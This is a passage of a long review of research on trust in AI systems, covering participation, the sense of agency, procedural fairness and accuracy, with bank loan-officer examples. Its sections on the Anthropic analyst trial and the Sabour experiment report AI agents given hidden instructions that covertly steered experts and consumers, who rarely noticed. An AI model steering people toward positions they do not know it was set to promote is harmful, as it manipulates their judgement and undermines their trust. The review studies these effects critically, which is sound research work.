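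Trust showed no detectable fall in this study, although 114 of the 124 people who could change the agent's actions did so at least once. This suggests that handling errors does not always lower trust, but the researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium effect and could have missed a small loss. People who could edit the plans were less confident in them, and people who could change the actions were less confident in the outcome. They also found the work more demanding. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than the models behind agents in 2026, so people today would probably find fewer errors to correct and more good plans that their edits could make worse.

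In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen studied an agent that didn't ask before acting. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five tasks. It looked up a payment deadline in a folder, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared internship offers, planned a schedule and checked which file to submit for an assignment. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

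| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Sending an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking a submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Trust differed between the tasks (χ²(4) = 16.08, p = 0.003), and so did students' wish to approve the agent's actions (χ²(4) = 34.95, p < 0.001). All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them. One admitted telling it to send the email, but still thought that "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". The researchers call this delegation regret, in which people accept that the agent did the job well enough but regret that it acted without their authorization. Delegation regret also appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students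 were surprised that the agent had saved a file.

The researchers suggest that trust fell because an email can't be taken back and somebody else sees it. That is plausible, since the students were much more relaxed about the submission check, where mistakes could cost them marks but they could still look at the file themselves. However, they also rated the email as the least successful task, so part of the drop in trust may reflect how well they thought the agent did, and they all did the tasks in the same order. The study is good evidence that people want to approve such actions, but it can't show that approving them would raise trust, because no version of the agent asked for permission.

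In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people who could approve or change every action did not trust the agent significantly more than the others did. Their payments were simulated, whereas the students watched a real email go out, though it went only to a test account. The two results are still compatible if approval makes people willing to hand over a task without changing what they think of the agent. Adjustable forecasts similarly increased use without a clear rise in trust.

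### Which kinds of participation help?

| What people did | Effect on trust | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Added words to a moderation system's list | Higher | Molina and Sundar |
| Corrected answers or named words for a weak model that they expected to learn | Higher | Smith-Renner and colleagues |
| Named words for a good model that explained nothing | Lower | Smith-Renner and colleagues |
| Repaired obvious errors by hand | Lower in 2020, no clear effect in 2026 | Honeycutt and colleagues |
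| Chose the words that explain a classification | No clear effect | Honeycutt and colleagues |
| Edited an agent's plan or approved its actions | No clear effect | *Plan-Then-Execute* |

Participation seems most likely to raise trust when people can tell a system something they expect it to use. It is most likely to lower trust when it means repairing obvious errors one by one, though the evidence for that is weaker than the papers' titles suggest. No one has shown that approving or editing an agent's work, or having to decide before seeing a system's advice, raises or lowers trust. In the Bremen study, deciding first made no overall difference to trust.

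A bank could have loan officers correct a model in a way that lowers their trust in it or in a way that raises it. An officer who has to retype every income figure the model misreads will spend much of the working day on its errors, and may come to think it worse than it is. If the officer can instead tell the model once that seasonal workers' incomes vary over the year, trust may well rise, at least until the next batch of applications shows whether the model has learned from the correction.

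## Is it real influence or the feeling of influence that matters?

Suppose a loan officer tells the model that seasonal workers' incomes vary over the year, and the software displays a thank-you message but never uses the comment. The officer had no influence but may feel influential for months, especially if few seasonal workers apply. An officer at another branch might make a comment that changes hundreds of recommendations and never hear about it. If the agency account is right, the officer whose comment did nothing should trust the model more.

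Real influence, like an error rate, can affect trust only if somebody notices it. So it matters how closely the feeling of influence matches real influence, which psychologists have studied for decades. There is much less evidence on whether the feeling raises trust.

### How the sense of agency arises

According to a common view in psychology, the sense of agency comes from a match between what a person intended, what they did and what happened next. Someone who presses a light switch, for example, intends to turn on the light and expects it to come on at once. If it does, they feel that they turned it on. If it comes on before they touch the switch, or three seconds after they press it, the feeling is weaker. People hardly notice the feeling while everything matches, and become aware of it mostly when something goes wrong.

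In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) distinguish this background feeling from the judgement of agency, which people make afterwards when they think about who caused something. Researchers use intentional binding to measure the feeling and rating scales to measure the judgement.

If the feeling of agency depends on a match, people should sometimes have it without having caused anything. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by Wegner and colleagues in which participants wore a smock and kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter behind them reached forward through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms, particularly when they heard instructions announcing the movements beforehand. Similarly, gamblers sometimes bet more because they started the bet themselves, although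 the odds are the same.

Automation can break the match, because the computer forms part of the plan or carries out part of the action. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (2023) cites a 2012 study by Berberian and colleagues in which people steered an aircraft in a flight simulator with different levels of automation. The more the simulator did by itself, the weaker the sense of agency people showed, both in their ratings and in intentional binding.

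But some automation has the opposite effect. In a pointing task by Wen and colleagues, the computer ignored people's wrong commands. These people had less real control than people whose commands were all carried out, yet they felt more agency, presumably because the pointer went where they wanted. Ueda and colleagues found that felt agency increased up to medium levels of automation and fell once the computer did more than 90% of the work, even though performance was still improving. A more accurate system can therefore make people feel more in control by getting them the result they wanted, which makes it harder to separate the agency account from the accuracy account.

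### A reliable system that people accepted more but felt less control over

The 2023 paper also reports an experiment that measured both people's sense of agency and their acceptance of a system. Forty people in Paris took part, and the analysis covered 34. They watched a cloud of dots drift left or right and avoided it by pressing the arrow key for the opposite direction. They chose the arrow themselves on half of the trials, and an assistance system chose it for them on the other half. The system was worse than the average participant, about as good, or better. It also displayed its confidence in its choice, from 1 to 100, on half of the trials.

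A sound followed each key press, and when people underestimated the delay between the two (intentional binding), the researchers took it as a sign of agency. People then learned whether the choice had been right, so they could tell how good the system was. After each block of trials, they rated how useful the system was and how satisfied they were with it.

| Measure | Least reliable system | Most reliable system |
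|---|---|---|
| Shortening of the felt delay, confidence shown | 184 ms | 121 ms |
| Shortening of the felt delay, confidence not shown | 134 ms | 134 ms |
| Usefulness | 45 | 67 |
| Satisfaction | 39 | 74 |

(The figures for trials without a confidence score follow from the paper's other averages.) People clearly preferred the reliable system. If acceptance depended on the sense of agency, they should have preferred the unreliable one, at least when it showed a confidence score.

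The paper's abstract also reports that the sense of agency was higher with the "most explicable" system. That is a generous reading, because the only explanation the system gave was its confidence score, and the averages imply that showing the score increased the shortening by only about 12 milliseconds overall, which was not significant. The increase came from the least reliable system. With the most reliable one, the shortening was, if anything, slightly smaller when people saw the score.

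However, binding probably did not measure how far people felt the decision was theirs. When the system showed no confidence score, the shortening was 156 milliseconds on trials where the system had chosen the arrow and 121 milliseconds on trials where people chose for themselves. Few people would say they feel more in charge when a computer decides for them. The researchers suggest that binding reflects how much mental effort people put into staying in control, which would explain why it was stronger with a bad system. They deliberately left out ratings of control, because answering those questions could have affected the acceptance ratings. That was sensible, but it left the study without a second measure of agency that could settle the matter.

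So the experiment is good evidence that acceptance depends on reliability, but weaker evidence that it doesn't depend on the feeling of agency. Acceptance also isn't quite the same as trust, since someone can find a system useful and still check everything it does.

### Explanations and instructions

*Aligning Minds and Machines*, a 2026 preprint, tested whether explanations can restore the feeling of control that automation takes away. In a simulated self-driving car, people reported less control when the AI assisted them than when they steered. Explanations partly restored the feeling, especially when the AI gave both proximal reasons (presumably about the immediate manoeuvre) and distal ones (about the wider goal). They helped less when people had stated an intention and the car then did something else.

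That fits the idea of a match. An explanation can make the car's next move easier to anticipate, but it can't turn an unwanted move into the one the person intended. It also gives the person no extra power over the car, so any control people feel because of it is only a feeling.

Didion and colleagues studied what happens when people give a computer an instruction and it acts for them. In their second experiment, 50 people played a game in which a ghost moved left or right and won or lost points. In some rounds, people chose the direction with an arrow key. In others, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. A synthetic voice then announced the direction, and the ghost moved.

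The gap between the key press and the voice felt shorter than it was, by about 42 milliseconds on average after a statistical correction. The gap between the voice and the ghost's movement did not feel shorter, and choosing the direction made no detectable difference to how long either gap felt. Didion and colleagues conclude that people had no immediate feeling of agency over the final outcome. In their ratings, however, people who had chosen the direction mostly judged that they had caused the movement, and people who had pressed the space bar mostly judged that they hadn't, even when the ghost won points.

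The feeling may have been missing partly because of how the experiment measured it. The experiment used the gap between the voice and the movement, but the computer produced both, so neither was the participant's own action. Measuring the full interval from the key press to the movement would have been a fairer test.

The ratings are more interesting for the agency account because people judged their influence correctly. This was easy, since the ghost went left a moment after they pressed "left" and there was no one else to credit. Didion and colleagues recommend that designers encourage people to reflect on what they have caused instead of relying on the immediate feeling. It is less certain whether reflection helps when influence is harder to see.

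### Controls that do nothing

In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2018) gave people a social media feed with settings that were supposed to change which posts appeared. Some settings worked, and others had random effects. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did not change as they expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings were random.

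This is the clearest case of people benefiting from control they didn't have. The benefit probably depends on how hard a feed is to check, since nobody knows which posts they would otherwise have seen. If a bank gave its loan officers a dummy slider for how much a recent job change should count, an officer could find out in a minute that it did nothing by running the same application at two settings.

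Satisfaction with a feed also differs from trust in advice. Nobody in that experiment had to make a decision and answer for it. And the settings may have pleased people for a reason unrelated to agency, such as a sense that the designers cared what users wanted.

Honeycutt and colleagues came closer to testing trust when they falsely told people that the face detector was learning from them. The claim had no detectable effect, perhaps because people didn't fully believe it.

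A cleaner experiment would put loan officers in groups of three. One officer gets a slider that changes the model's recommendations. The second gets an identical slider that does nothing, and sees the recommendations the first officer's slider produced. The third sees the same recommendations without a slider. Since accuracy is identical for all three, it can't explain any difference in trust. If both officers with sliders trusted the model more than the third, the appearance of control would be enough to raise trust. If only the officer with the working slider did, people would be responding to influence they could see. The experimenter would also have to record perceived accuracy, since a slider might raise it.

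### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The loan officer with a dummy slider has no influence on the recommendation. Professionals more often have full power over a decision and use very little of it. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, tested the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter.

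Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* reports a randomized trial with 50 analysts experienced in causal inference, which means estimating from data what effect something had. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A Chinese account of the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), reports that 65% had a postgraduate degree or more than six years' experience, and that all had passed a test on causal inference.

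The analysts had data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, but hadn't said what it meant by productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four choices that the analysts faced on the way:

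| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time, in farms with and without the service | Levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled in the service | The whole membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By how much each produces |

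A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, and each choice could shift the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. Without the analysts' knowledge, a separate coin flip for each analyst and each decision determined which option the agent favoured. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned side honestly, without falsifying data, and to switch sides if the data clearly favoured the other option.

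The analysts chose the agent's side on 86% of the four analytical decisions, where chance would give 50%. In other words, an option's share was about 86% when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered four quantities to estimate:

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's lean | p |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | < 0.001 |
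| Switching after already taking a side | 53 points | < 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |

Analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. But on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position, according to a German account, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

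Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None of them suspected that the agent had been assigned its views.

### Did the analysts misjudge their own influence?

It seems wrong to call this trial subliminal manipulation, because the agent argued its case openly and only the coin flip was hidden. 新智元 quotes Alex Imas, whom it describes as a Google DeepMind researcher, calling it a classic example. In the popular version of the trial, experts obeyed a machine and believed they had decided for themselves.

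The 86% and the 52% also refer to different decisions. The agent strongly influenced the four analytical choices, but the ownership question was about the final recommendation. The direct effect of the agent's lean on that recommendation was much smaller and not statistically significant. An analyst who accepted the agent's four suggestions, looked at the resulting estimate and then decided for herself whether to extend the service had some reason to call the recommendation her own.

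Still, the analyst may have had less choice than she thought. Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The agent could therefore affect the recommendation through the earlier steps, even if the analyst made the recommendation alone. This result is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and covered at most 50 recommendations.

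The 15% is weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks, because someone who has to justify measuring yield per hectare will normally give reasons for that measure rather than say who suggested it. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Turner concludes more modestly that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence, and the trial supports that well.

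Nearly half of the analysts did not rate the recommendation as more their own, although they all had complete outcome control, since they could overrule the agent at any point. Others in the same trial felt that the recommendation was theirs even after the agent had settled most of the analysis.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not overreliance, and it is hard to say how much the analysts should have followed it. They may have deferred because it was good at the rest of the work. Eleven other analysts chose to do the task without AI, and six of their analyses (55%) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. This comparison shows little about the agent's benefit, because the group was small and selected itself. But an analyst who watches an agent write sound code may well start to accept its opinions even on questions that have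 no right answer.

The trial has other limits. It used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the field. KIberblick reports that nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience in data analysis. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their plan after the first 17 analysts had started, so early results could have influenced it, but this matters little for an effect as large as 72 points. The agent also had instructions to favour one side. Ordinary agents don't, but they still have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned views, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs.

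### What the trial can say about trust

The researchers apparently asked the analysts about their trust in AI, but only as a trait they already had before the trial. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese account, lists this trust with experience, education and self-rated expertise among the factors that did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The trial would have had trouble detecting such a link, because it had only 50 participants and most of them followed the agent nearly all the time. It also didn't vary the agent's accuracy or what the analysts could do, so it can't show whether either one raises trust.

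Two other experiments suggest that people's opinion of an adviser is a poor guide to how much it has influenced them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes one by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, with 233 participants. Unlike in the analysts' task, one option was better by design. Participants rated the options in decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy, consulted an AI adviser, then rated them again. Advisers with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option multiplied the odds of preferring one by roughly five to eight. For the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants called the two versions of the steering adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. Participants seem to have noticed that something was wrong, but not nearly enough to protect them from being steered.

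Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found the reverse. Participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or got no advice, and then decided whether to donate. They judged the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the donation decisions did not differ between the groups. The chatbots could still have talked some people into donating and others out of it, but the result shows that higher reported trust need not change what people do overall.

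### What is left of the agency account

The agency account is right only if people's *feeling* of influence raises their trust. Giving people more power, or more to do, doesn't test this unless the experiment also measures the feeling, because some people will overlook real power and others will feel influential without having any power. Molina and Sundar's content-moderation experiment is still the best direct support, since they attributed the rise in trust to a stronger sense of agency. The 2023 experiment in Paris is evidence against the account, but its measure of agency is too doubtful for the result to count for much.

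If the account is right, a bank could raise its officers' trust with a well-made explanation or a slider whose effect is hard to test, without making the model more accurate or giving the officers more influence. The officers might also take responsibility for results they had hardly affected, as the people with random feed settings did. Their signatures on loan decisions would then be poor evidence that anyone had exercised independent judgement.

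KIberblick advises people who work with agents to write down which way they lean before asking. This may not make them more independent. The analysts with a view of their own still switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed, and in the Bremen study people who answered first accepted more of the wrong advice. But a bank that kept its officers' first answers could count how often the model changed them, which the officers probably couldn't say.

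## How does judging a system fair relate to trusting it?

Long before psychologists studied AI, their research on courts and workplaces found that people sometimes benefit from having a say even if it changes nothing. They attributed this to people finding a procedure fairer, and accepting its result more readily, when they have had a say. If people also trust what they find fair, participation could raise trust in an AI system without giving anyone more power.

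Most of this research is about people affected by a decision, or onlookers who read about how a decision affects someone else. A loan officer who decides on other people's applications is in neither group, so the findings may not apply to loan officers.

### Why having a say seems fair

In their 1975 theory of procedural justice, Thibaut and Walker argued that people judge a procedure by how much control it gives them over the evidence and the result. On this view, people value having a say because it helps them get what they want.

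Lind, Kanfer and Earley found in 1990 that being able to give an opinion can make a procedure seem fairer even when the opinion can't change the decision. They had students do a task with a work goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke too late still found the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did, though less fair than those who spoke in time did.

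Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, draw on this research and give two reasons why influence over a procedure makes it seem fair: people can steer the result in their favour, and having influence shows them that the authority respects them. A model can't respect anybody, so this sense of respect probably depends on the people responsible for the model, such as a manager who asks the loan officers what they think of the software.

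People may not need to use their say to find a procedure fair. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, the opportunity to speak predicted how fair people found the procedure, but actually speaking did not. According to Bies in *Beyond 'Voice'*, people also judge a procedure by whether the decision-maker justifies the decision, regardless of how much say they had in it.

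The benefit may disappear when people notice that nobody is listening. An LSE blog describes a survey of 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare institution about "pseudo voice", where a manager only pretends to be interested in their views. Employees who suspected this spoke up less, and their teams had more conflict. The survey can't show which came first, and conflict in a team may well lead its manager to stop listening. The contrast with the 1990 experiment is still plausible, because the students who spoke too late to affect the decision knew it. A bank that has already chosen its model can say so and still ask for the officers' concerns, which is less risky than collecting their corrections and quietly discarding them.

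### Fairness and trust in four decisions at work

Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, measured both perceived fairness and trust. (Min Kyung Lee, who also led the 2019 paper, is not the Lee of Lee and See.) The 228 participants were onlookers who each read about one decision that either a manager or an algorithm had made about a worker. They rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was to the worker and how much they trusted the manager or algorithm to make good decisions of that kind.

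| Decision | Fairness, manager | Fairness, algorithm | Trust, manager | Trust, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Calling a barista in to work | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Selecting job applicants | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating customer calls | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

For maintenance and shifts, which Lee regarded as needing mechanical skills, the manager and the algorithm did not differ significantly in perceived fairness or trustworthiness. For hiring and evaluation, which need human skills, people found the algorithm less fair and less trustworthy (p < 0.0001 for both). Lee had predicted that the algorithm would seem fairer on these tasks because it has no favourites. Some participants mentioned this, but most thought its decisions were unfair because a computer wasn't competent to judge a tone of voice or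 recognise a good applicant.

The eight pairs of average fairness and trust ratings correlate at about 0.97. Correlations between averages are usually higher than correlations between individuals' ratings. Each rating came from a single question, and the trust question was about "good-quality" decisions, which made it close to a question about perceived accuracy. Doubts about the algorithm's ability could have lowered both ratings without either one affecting the other.

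The barista had to come in at a few hours' notice, and people gave low ratings whether a manager or an algorithm had called him in, because they disliked the short notice. They can't have thought algorithms especially bad at scheduling, since 21 people in a pilot survey had rated algorithms slightly better at it than managers. About half of those who read about the manager called the decision unfair because of the short notice and didn't trust the manager to decide well next time. Here unfairness does seem to have lowered trust, but this is one scenario, and it differed from the others in more than the short notice.

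### What makes a decision seem fair to the person it affects?

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied people who believed they were the subjects of an algorithm's decision. They told workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, that an algorithm would decide who received a qualification that gives access to better-paid work. The workers read how the algorithm was developed and how often it made mistakes for each gender, age group and race. The researchers then chose at random whether to tell each worker that they had passed or failed.

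Among the 579 workers in the analysis, failing lowered perceived fairness by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale. Learning that the algorithm made more mistakes for some groups than for others lowered it by only 0.40. The descriptions of the procedure (who had built the algorithm, how much the organisation published about it and whether staff reviewed its decisions) together explained less than 1% of the variation in perceived fairness.

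This doesn't refute the research on having a say, because no version of the procedure gave the workers one. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), another experiment on decision subjects, found that people thought a procedure was fairer if they could contest the decision, but found no evidence that human oversight affected how fair it seemed. They may care more about being able to object than about whether a person checks the algorithm.

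Wang and colleagues didn't measure trust, and their fairness score included a statement about whether the process would make mistakes, so it partly reflects perceived accuracy. Their largest effect came from whether participants passed or failed, which has no clear counterpart for a loan officer. The closest equivalent might be whether a recommendation agrees with the officer's own view. If officers rate recommendations they agree with as fairer, their fairness ratings will partly measure agreement.

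### Dividing snacks

In the 2019 experiment, Lee and colleagues gave people real outcome control. The 71 participants, in 23 groups, shared out snacks they could take home, using Spliddit, a website that divides goods by a mathematical rule. They saw the division, then an explanation of it, and could then change it, first individually and then together. After each stage they rated how fair the result was.

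The explanation made some people think the division was fairer and others think it was less fair, for example when they discovered that someone else had done much better. The chance to change the division consistently improved perceived fairness, although only five of the 23 groups (22%) changed anything. This resembles the finding about the opportunity to speak and the finding that people like adjustable forecasts even when they can hardly adjust them.

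The interviews suggest other reasons for the improvement, though. Seventeen people said they had explored alternatives and realised that the algorithm's division might be the best available. For them, control was a way of checking the algorithm's work, so the improvement fits the accuracy account and the agency account equally well. For others, the benefit came from talking with the other people in the room, who acknowledged each other's wishes and explained why they wanted something.

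People were also less free to change the division than they seemed, because the screen showed how many points each person's share was worth. In one group, a member wanted to give their only item to someone who valued it more, and that person was happy to take it. But a third member pointed out how far the giver's score would fall, and the group kept the division as it was.

Every group went through the stages in the same order, so the discussion or familiarity could have caused the improvement. Participants were dividing their own snacks, so they were both decision-makers and decision subjects, whereas a loan officer doesn't get a better deal by changing a recommendation. Lee and colleagues didn't use a trust questionnaire either, but participants told them that reading how the rule worked was not enough to make them trust it.

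### Does a correlation of 0.78 show that fairness creates trust?

In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021), 58 people read about two applicants whom an automated system had refused a loan. The participants rated five statements about procedural fairness and six about the system's trustworthiness. The two scores correlated at 0.78, so they shared about 61% of their variance, compared with 6% for trust and agreement with the AI in the Bremen study.

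With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.65 and 0.86, which is still high. But part of the correlation comes from the wording. Three of the six trust statements open with phrases such as "Based on my understanding of the decision-making procedures", which invite people to base their trust on the procedures or the explanations. The fairness and trust statements also overlap in content. One fairness statement is about whether the procedures uphold moral standards, and one trust statement is about whether the system is "not opportunistic".

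Random noise in the answers has the opposite effect and makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Researchers can correct for this if they know the reliability of each score, which measures how consistently people answer the statements that belong together:

Corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Schoeffer and colleagues report only that every reliability was above 0.8. The corrected correlation would be 0.87 if both questionnaires had a reliability of 0.9, and about 0.97 if both were barely above 0.8. At 0.97, the two questionnaires would be measuring practically the same thing.

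The same data allow a rough test of whether people's answers simply reflect a general liking or dislike of the system. People also rated informational fairness, or how well the system explained itself, and this score correlated at 0.72 with trust and 0.47 with procedural fairness. If general liking were all that linked the three scores, the two kinds of fairness should correlate at no less than the product of their correlations with trust, 0.78 × 0.72 = 0.56. The actual 0.47 is slight evidence against this, but with 58 people the gap could easily be due to chance. A likelier explanation is that the trust score combines both kinds of fairness, as its wording encourages.

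The experiment also varied how much the system explained:

| What the system disclosed | Procedural fairness | Informational fairness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts it used about the applicant | 3.28 | 2.79 | 2.92 |
| The facts and their order of importance | 3.40 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| The facts, their order, and changes that would have led to approval | 3.91 | 3.92 | 3.83 |

The fullest explanation raised all three scores compared with the facts alone. An explanation can therefore increase both perceived fairness and trust, so some of the correlation would exist even if neither affected the other. Schoeffer and colleagues urge "utmost caution" about these numbers, which come from a pilot study.

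Other studies disagree on whether perceived fairness and trust are linked. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of how citizens see such decisions. Kasinidou and colleagues had found no correlation between perceived fairness and trust, while Shin and colleagues had concluded in several papers that fairness raises trust. The review describes Shin's analyses as causal, but if they rest on ratings that people gave at one sitting, the researchers assumed the direction of the effect. The review also found no validated scale for the perceived fairness of algorithms, so two studies of "fairness" may have measured different things.

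### Accuracy as a part of fairness

People often count accuracy as part of fairness. Starke and colleagues describe an experiment on predicting crime in which people thought it fairest to choose information based on whether it made the predictions more accurate. In another experiment they describe, on pretrial detention, people disliked the use of race and gender, but many more accepted it after learning that it could lead to better results for minorities. In *Perceived Algorithmic Fairness using Organizational Justice Theory*, a study of hiring, people preferred an algorithm that wrongly rejects good applicants from each group equally often to one that selects equal numbers from each group.

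In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked people about government decisions in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. People found it fairest when a human used an algorithm's assessment but kept a lot of control, and least fair when the algorithm decided alone. They seem to have preferred human control because they expected it to make the decisions more accurate. This conflicts somewhat with the 2023 experiment on decision subjects, which found no effect of human oversight. The results may differ because a person who only oversees an algorithm seems to add less than one who makes the decision.

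In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested how information about accuracy changes judgements of fairness. They studied infra-marginality, the problem that a model can treat two groups alike and still be more accurate for one because the groups differ. Suppose 90% of borrowers in one town repay their loans and 70% in another. A model that approves everybody applies the same rule to both towns, but it will be right about 90% of borrowers in the first and 70% in the second.

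The 85 participants, most of whom knew some machine learning, judged an AI system that detects cancer in patients of two races. In some questions, they first learned how accurate a model was when it used data from only one race. If the figures were 95% for Race A and 85% for Race B, they then rated the fairness of three possible final systems:

| Final system | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
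|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher level | 95% | 95% |
| Equal at the average | 90% | 90% |
| Unequal | 95% | 85% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, people thought the final system should be too. When they had no information about the separate models, they preferred the system that was 95% accurate for both races. But when the separate models differed, they gave the unequal system the highest average rating. That is strange, because the 95% system is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. The unequal system's lead over the 95% system was mostly not significant by the usual standard, but its lead over the averaged system was significant. Tong and colleagues think people used the separate models as a reference point. Some may also have doubted that 95% for both races was realistic.

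People also considered what caused the accuracy gap. If Race A had more training data and higher accuracy, no system was clearly the fairest, presumably because a shortage of data could have caused the gap. If Race A had more data but lower accuracy, people accepted the gap more readily.

The participants saw the kind of information a developer would have before deciding whether to use a model, which puts them closer to decision-makers than to patients. They never worked with the system, though, and Tong and colleagues didn't ask whether they trusted it. The sample was also selective, because only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey finished it and passed the checks on their answers. Still, the results mean that telling people about a model's accuracy in an experiment may also change how fair they think it is, so a change in trust could come from the accuracy or from the perceived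 fairness.

### Three ways to connect fairness and trust

Fairness and trust could go together because fairness creates trust, because participation creates both, or because people give a system they trust the benefit of the doubt. Each possibility predicts something different:

| Role of fairness | Direction | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|---|
| A separate source of trust | Fairness → trust | Trust falls if the errors fall mainly on one group, even when total accuracy and participation stay the same |
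| The route from participation to trust | Participation → fairness → trust | Participation raises trust only if it also makes the procedure seem fairer |
| A by-product of trust | Trust → fairness | A system that people have come to trust seems fairer, though its procedure is the same |

The barista's case supports the idea that fairness is a separate source of trust. So does Everett and colleagues' finding that morality was a better indicator of trust than performance for some AI systems. But fairness is hard to separate from accuracy, because people treat errors as unfair. Suppose two lending models each judge 100 women and 100 men and make 30 mistakes in total, so both are 85% accurate. The first makes 15 mistakes on each group, and the second makes 25 on women and 5 on men. If loan officers saw these figures and trusted the second model less, accuracy couldn't be the reason unless they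 misread the total.

Participation may increase trust by making decisions seem fairer. There is good evidence that it makes them seem fairer, since having a say, contesting a decision and changing how something was divided all had this effect on the people involved. The evidence that perceived fairness then increases trust comes mainly from correlations like the 0.78. Participation may well improve how people see the process without making them trust the result more. People who could adjust a model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process but not clearly more confident in the result, though satisfaction isn't quite the same as fairness.

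Some evidence for the by-product view comes from people who worked with an AI system themselves. In the 2023 experiment with a model biased against women, participants who generally trusted AI were more forgiving of indirect bias. But the researchers did not vary that trust, so something else about these people could explain the difference. Outcomes show a similar pattern among people subject to an algorithm's decisions. Wang and colleagues' participants thought the same algorithm was fairer when its decision favored them.

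All three could be partly true, and there is too little evidence about decision-makers to say which matters most. A loan officer can judge whether the model treats applicants fairly, which is what most of these questionnaires ask about. But the officer is also an employee who has to use software the bank chose, and research on having a say applies more directly to the officer's relationship with the bank. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) report that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the result is fair, while their opinion of the institution depends more on whether the procedure is fair. An officer whose bank asked for advice before buying the model might therefore think better of the bank and still doubt the model.

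## When accuracy and control conflict, which do people choose?

In experiments that vary both accuracy and control, people sometimes favour one and sometimes the other, depending on the decision and on how much accuracy is on offer. Hardly any of these experiments measured trust. The two would conflict if, for example, a bank had to choose between a lending model that is right 90% of the time and makes final decisions, and one that is right 80% of the time but can be overruled by loan officers. Officers who care mainly about accuracy should want the first model, unless they expect their own corrections to close the gap, while those who care mainly about having a say should want the second.

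### Investments and dates

*Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) follows up experiments the same researchers published in 2023. In the 2023 experiments, 1,192 people in Britain each read about either an algorithm or a human expert that would invest their money or find them a date. People generally accepted the decision and the agent more readily when the promised benefit was larger and when they had the final say. Whether the agent was human made a small difference in two of six comparisons and no clear difference in the other four.

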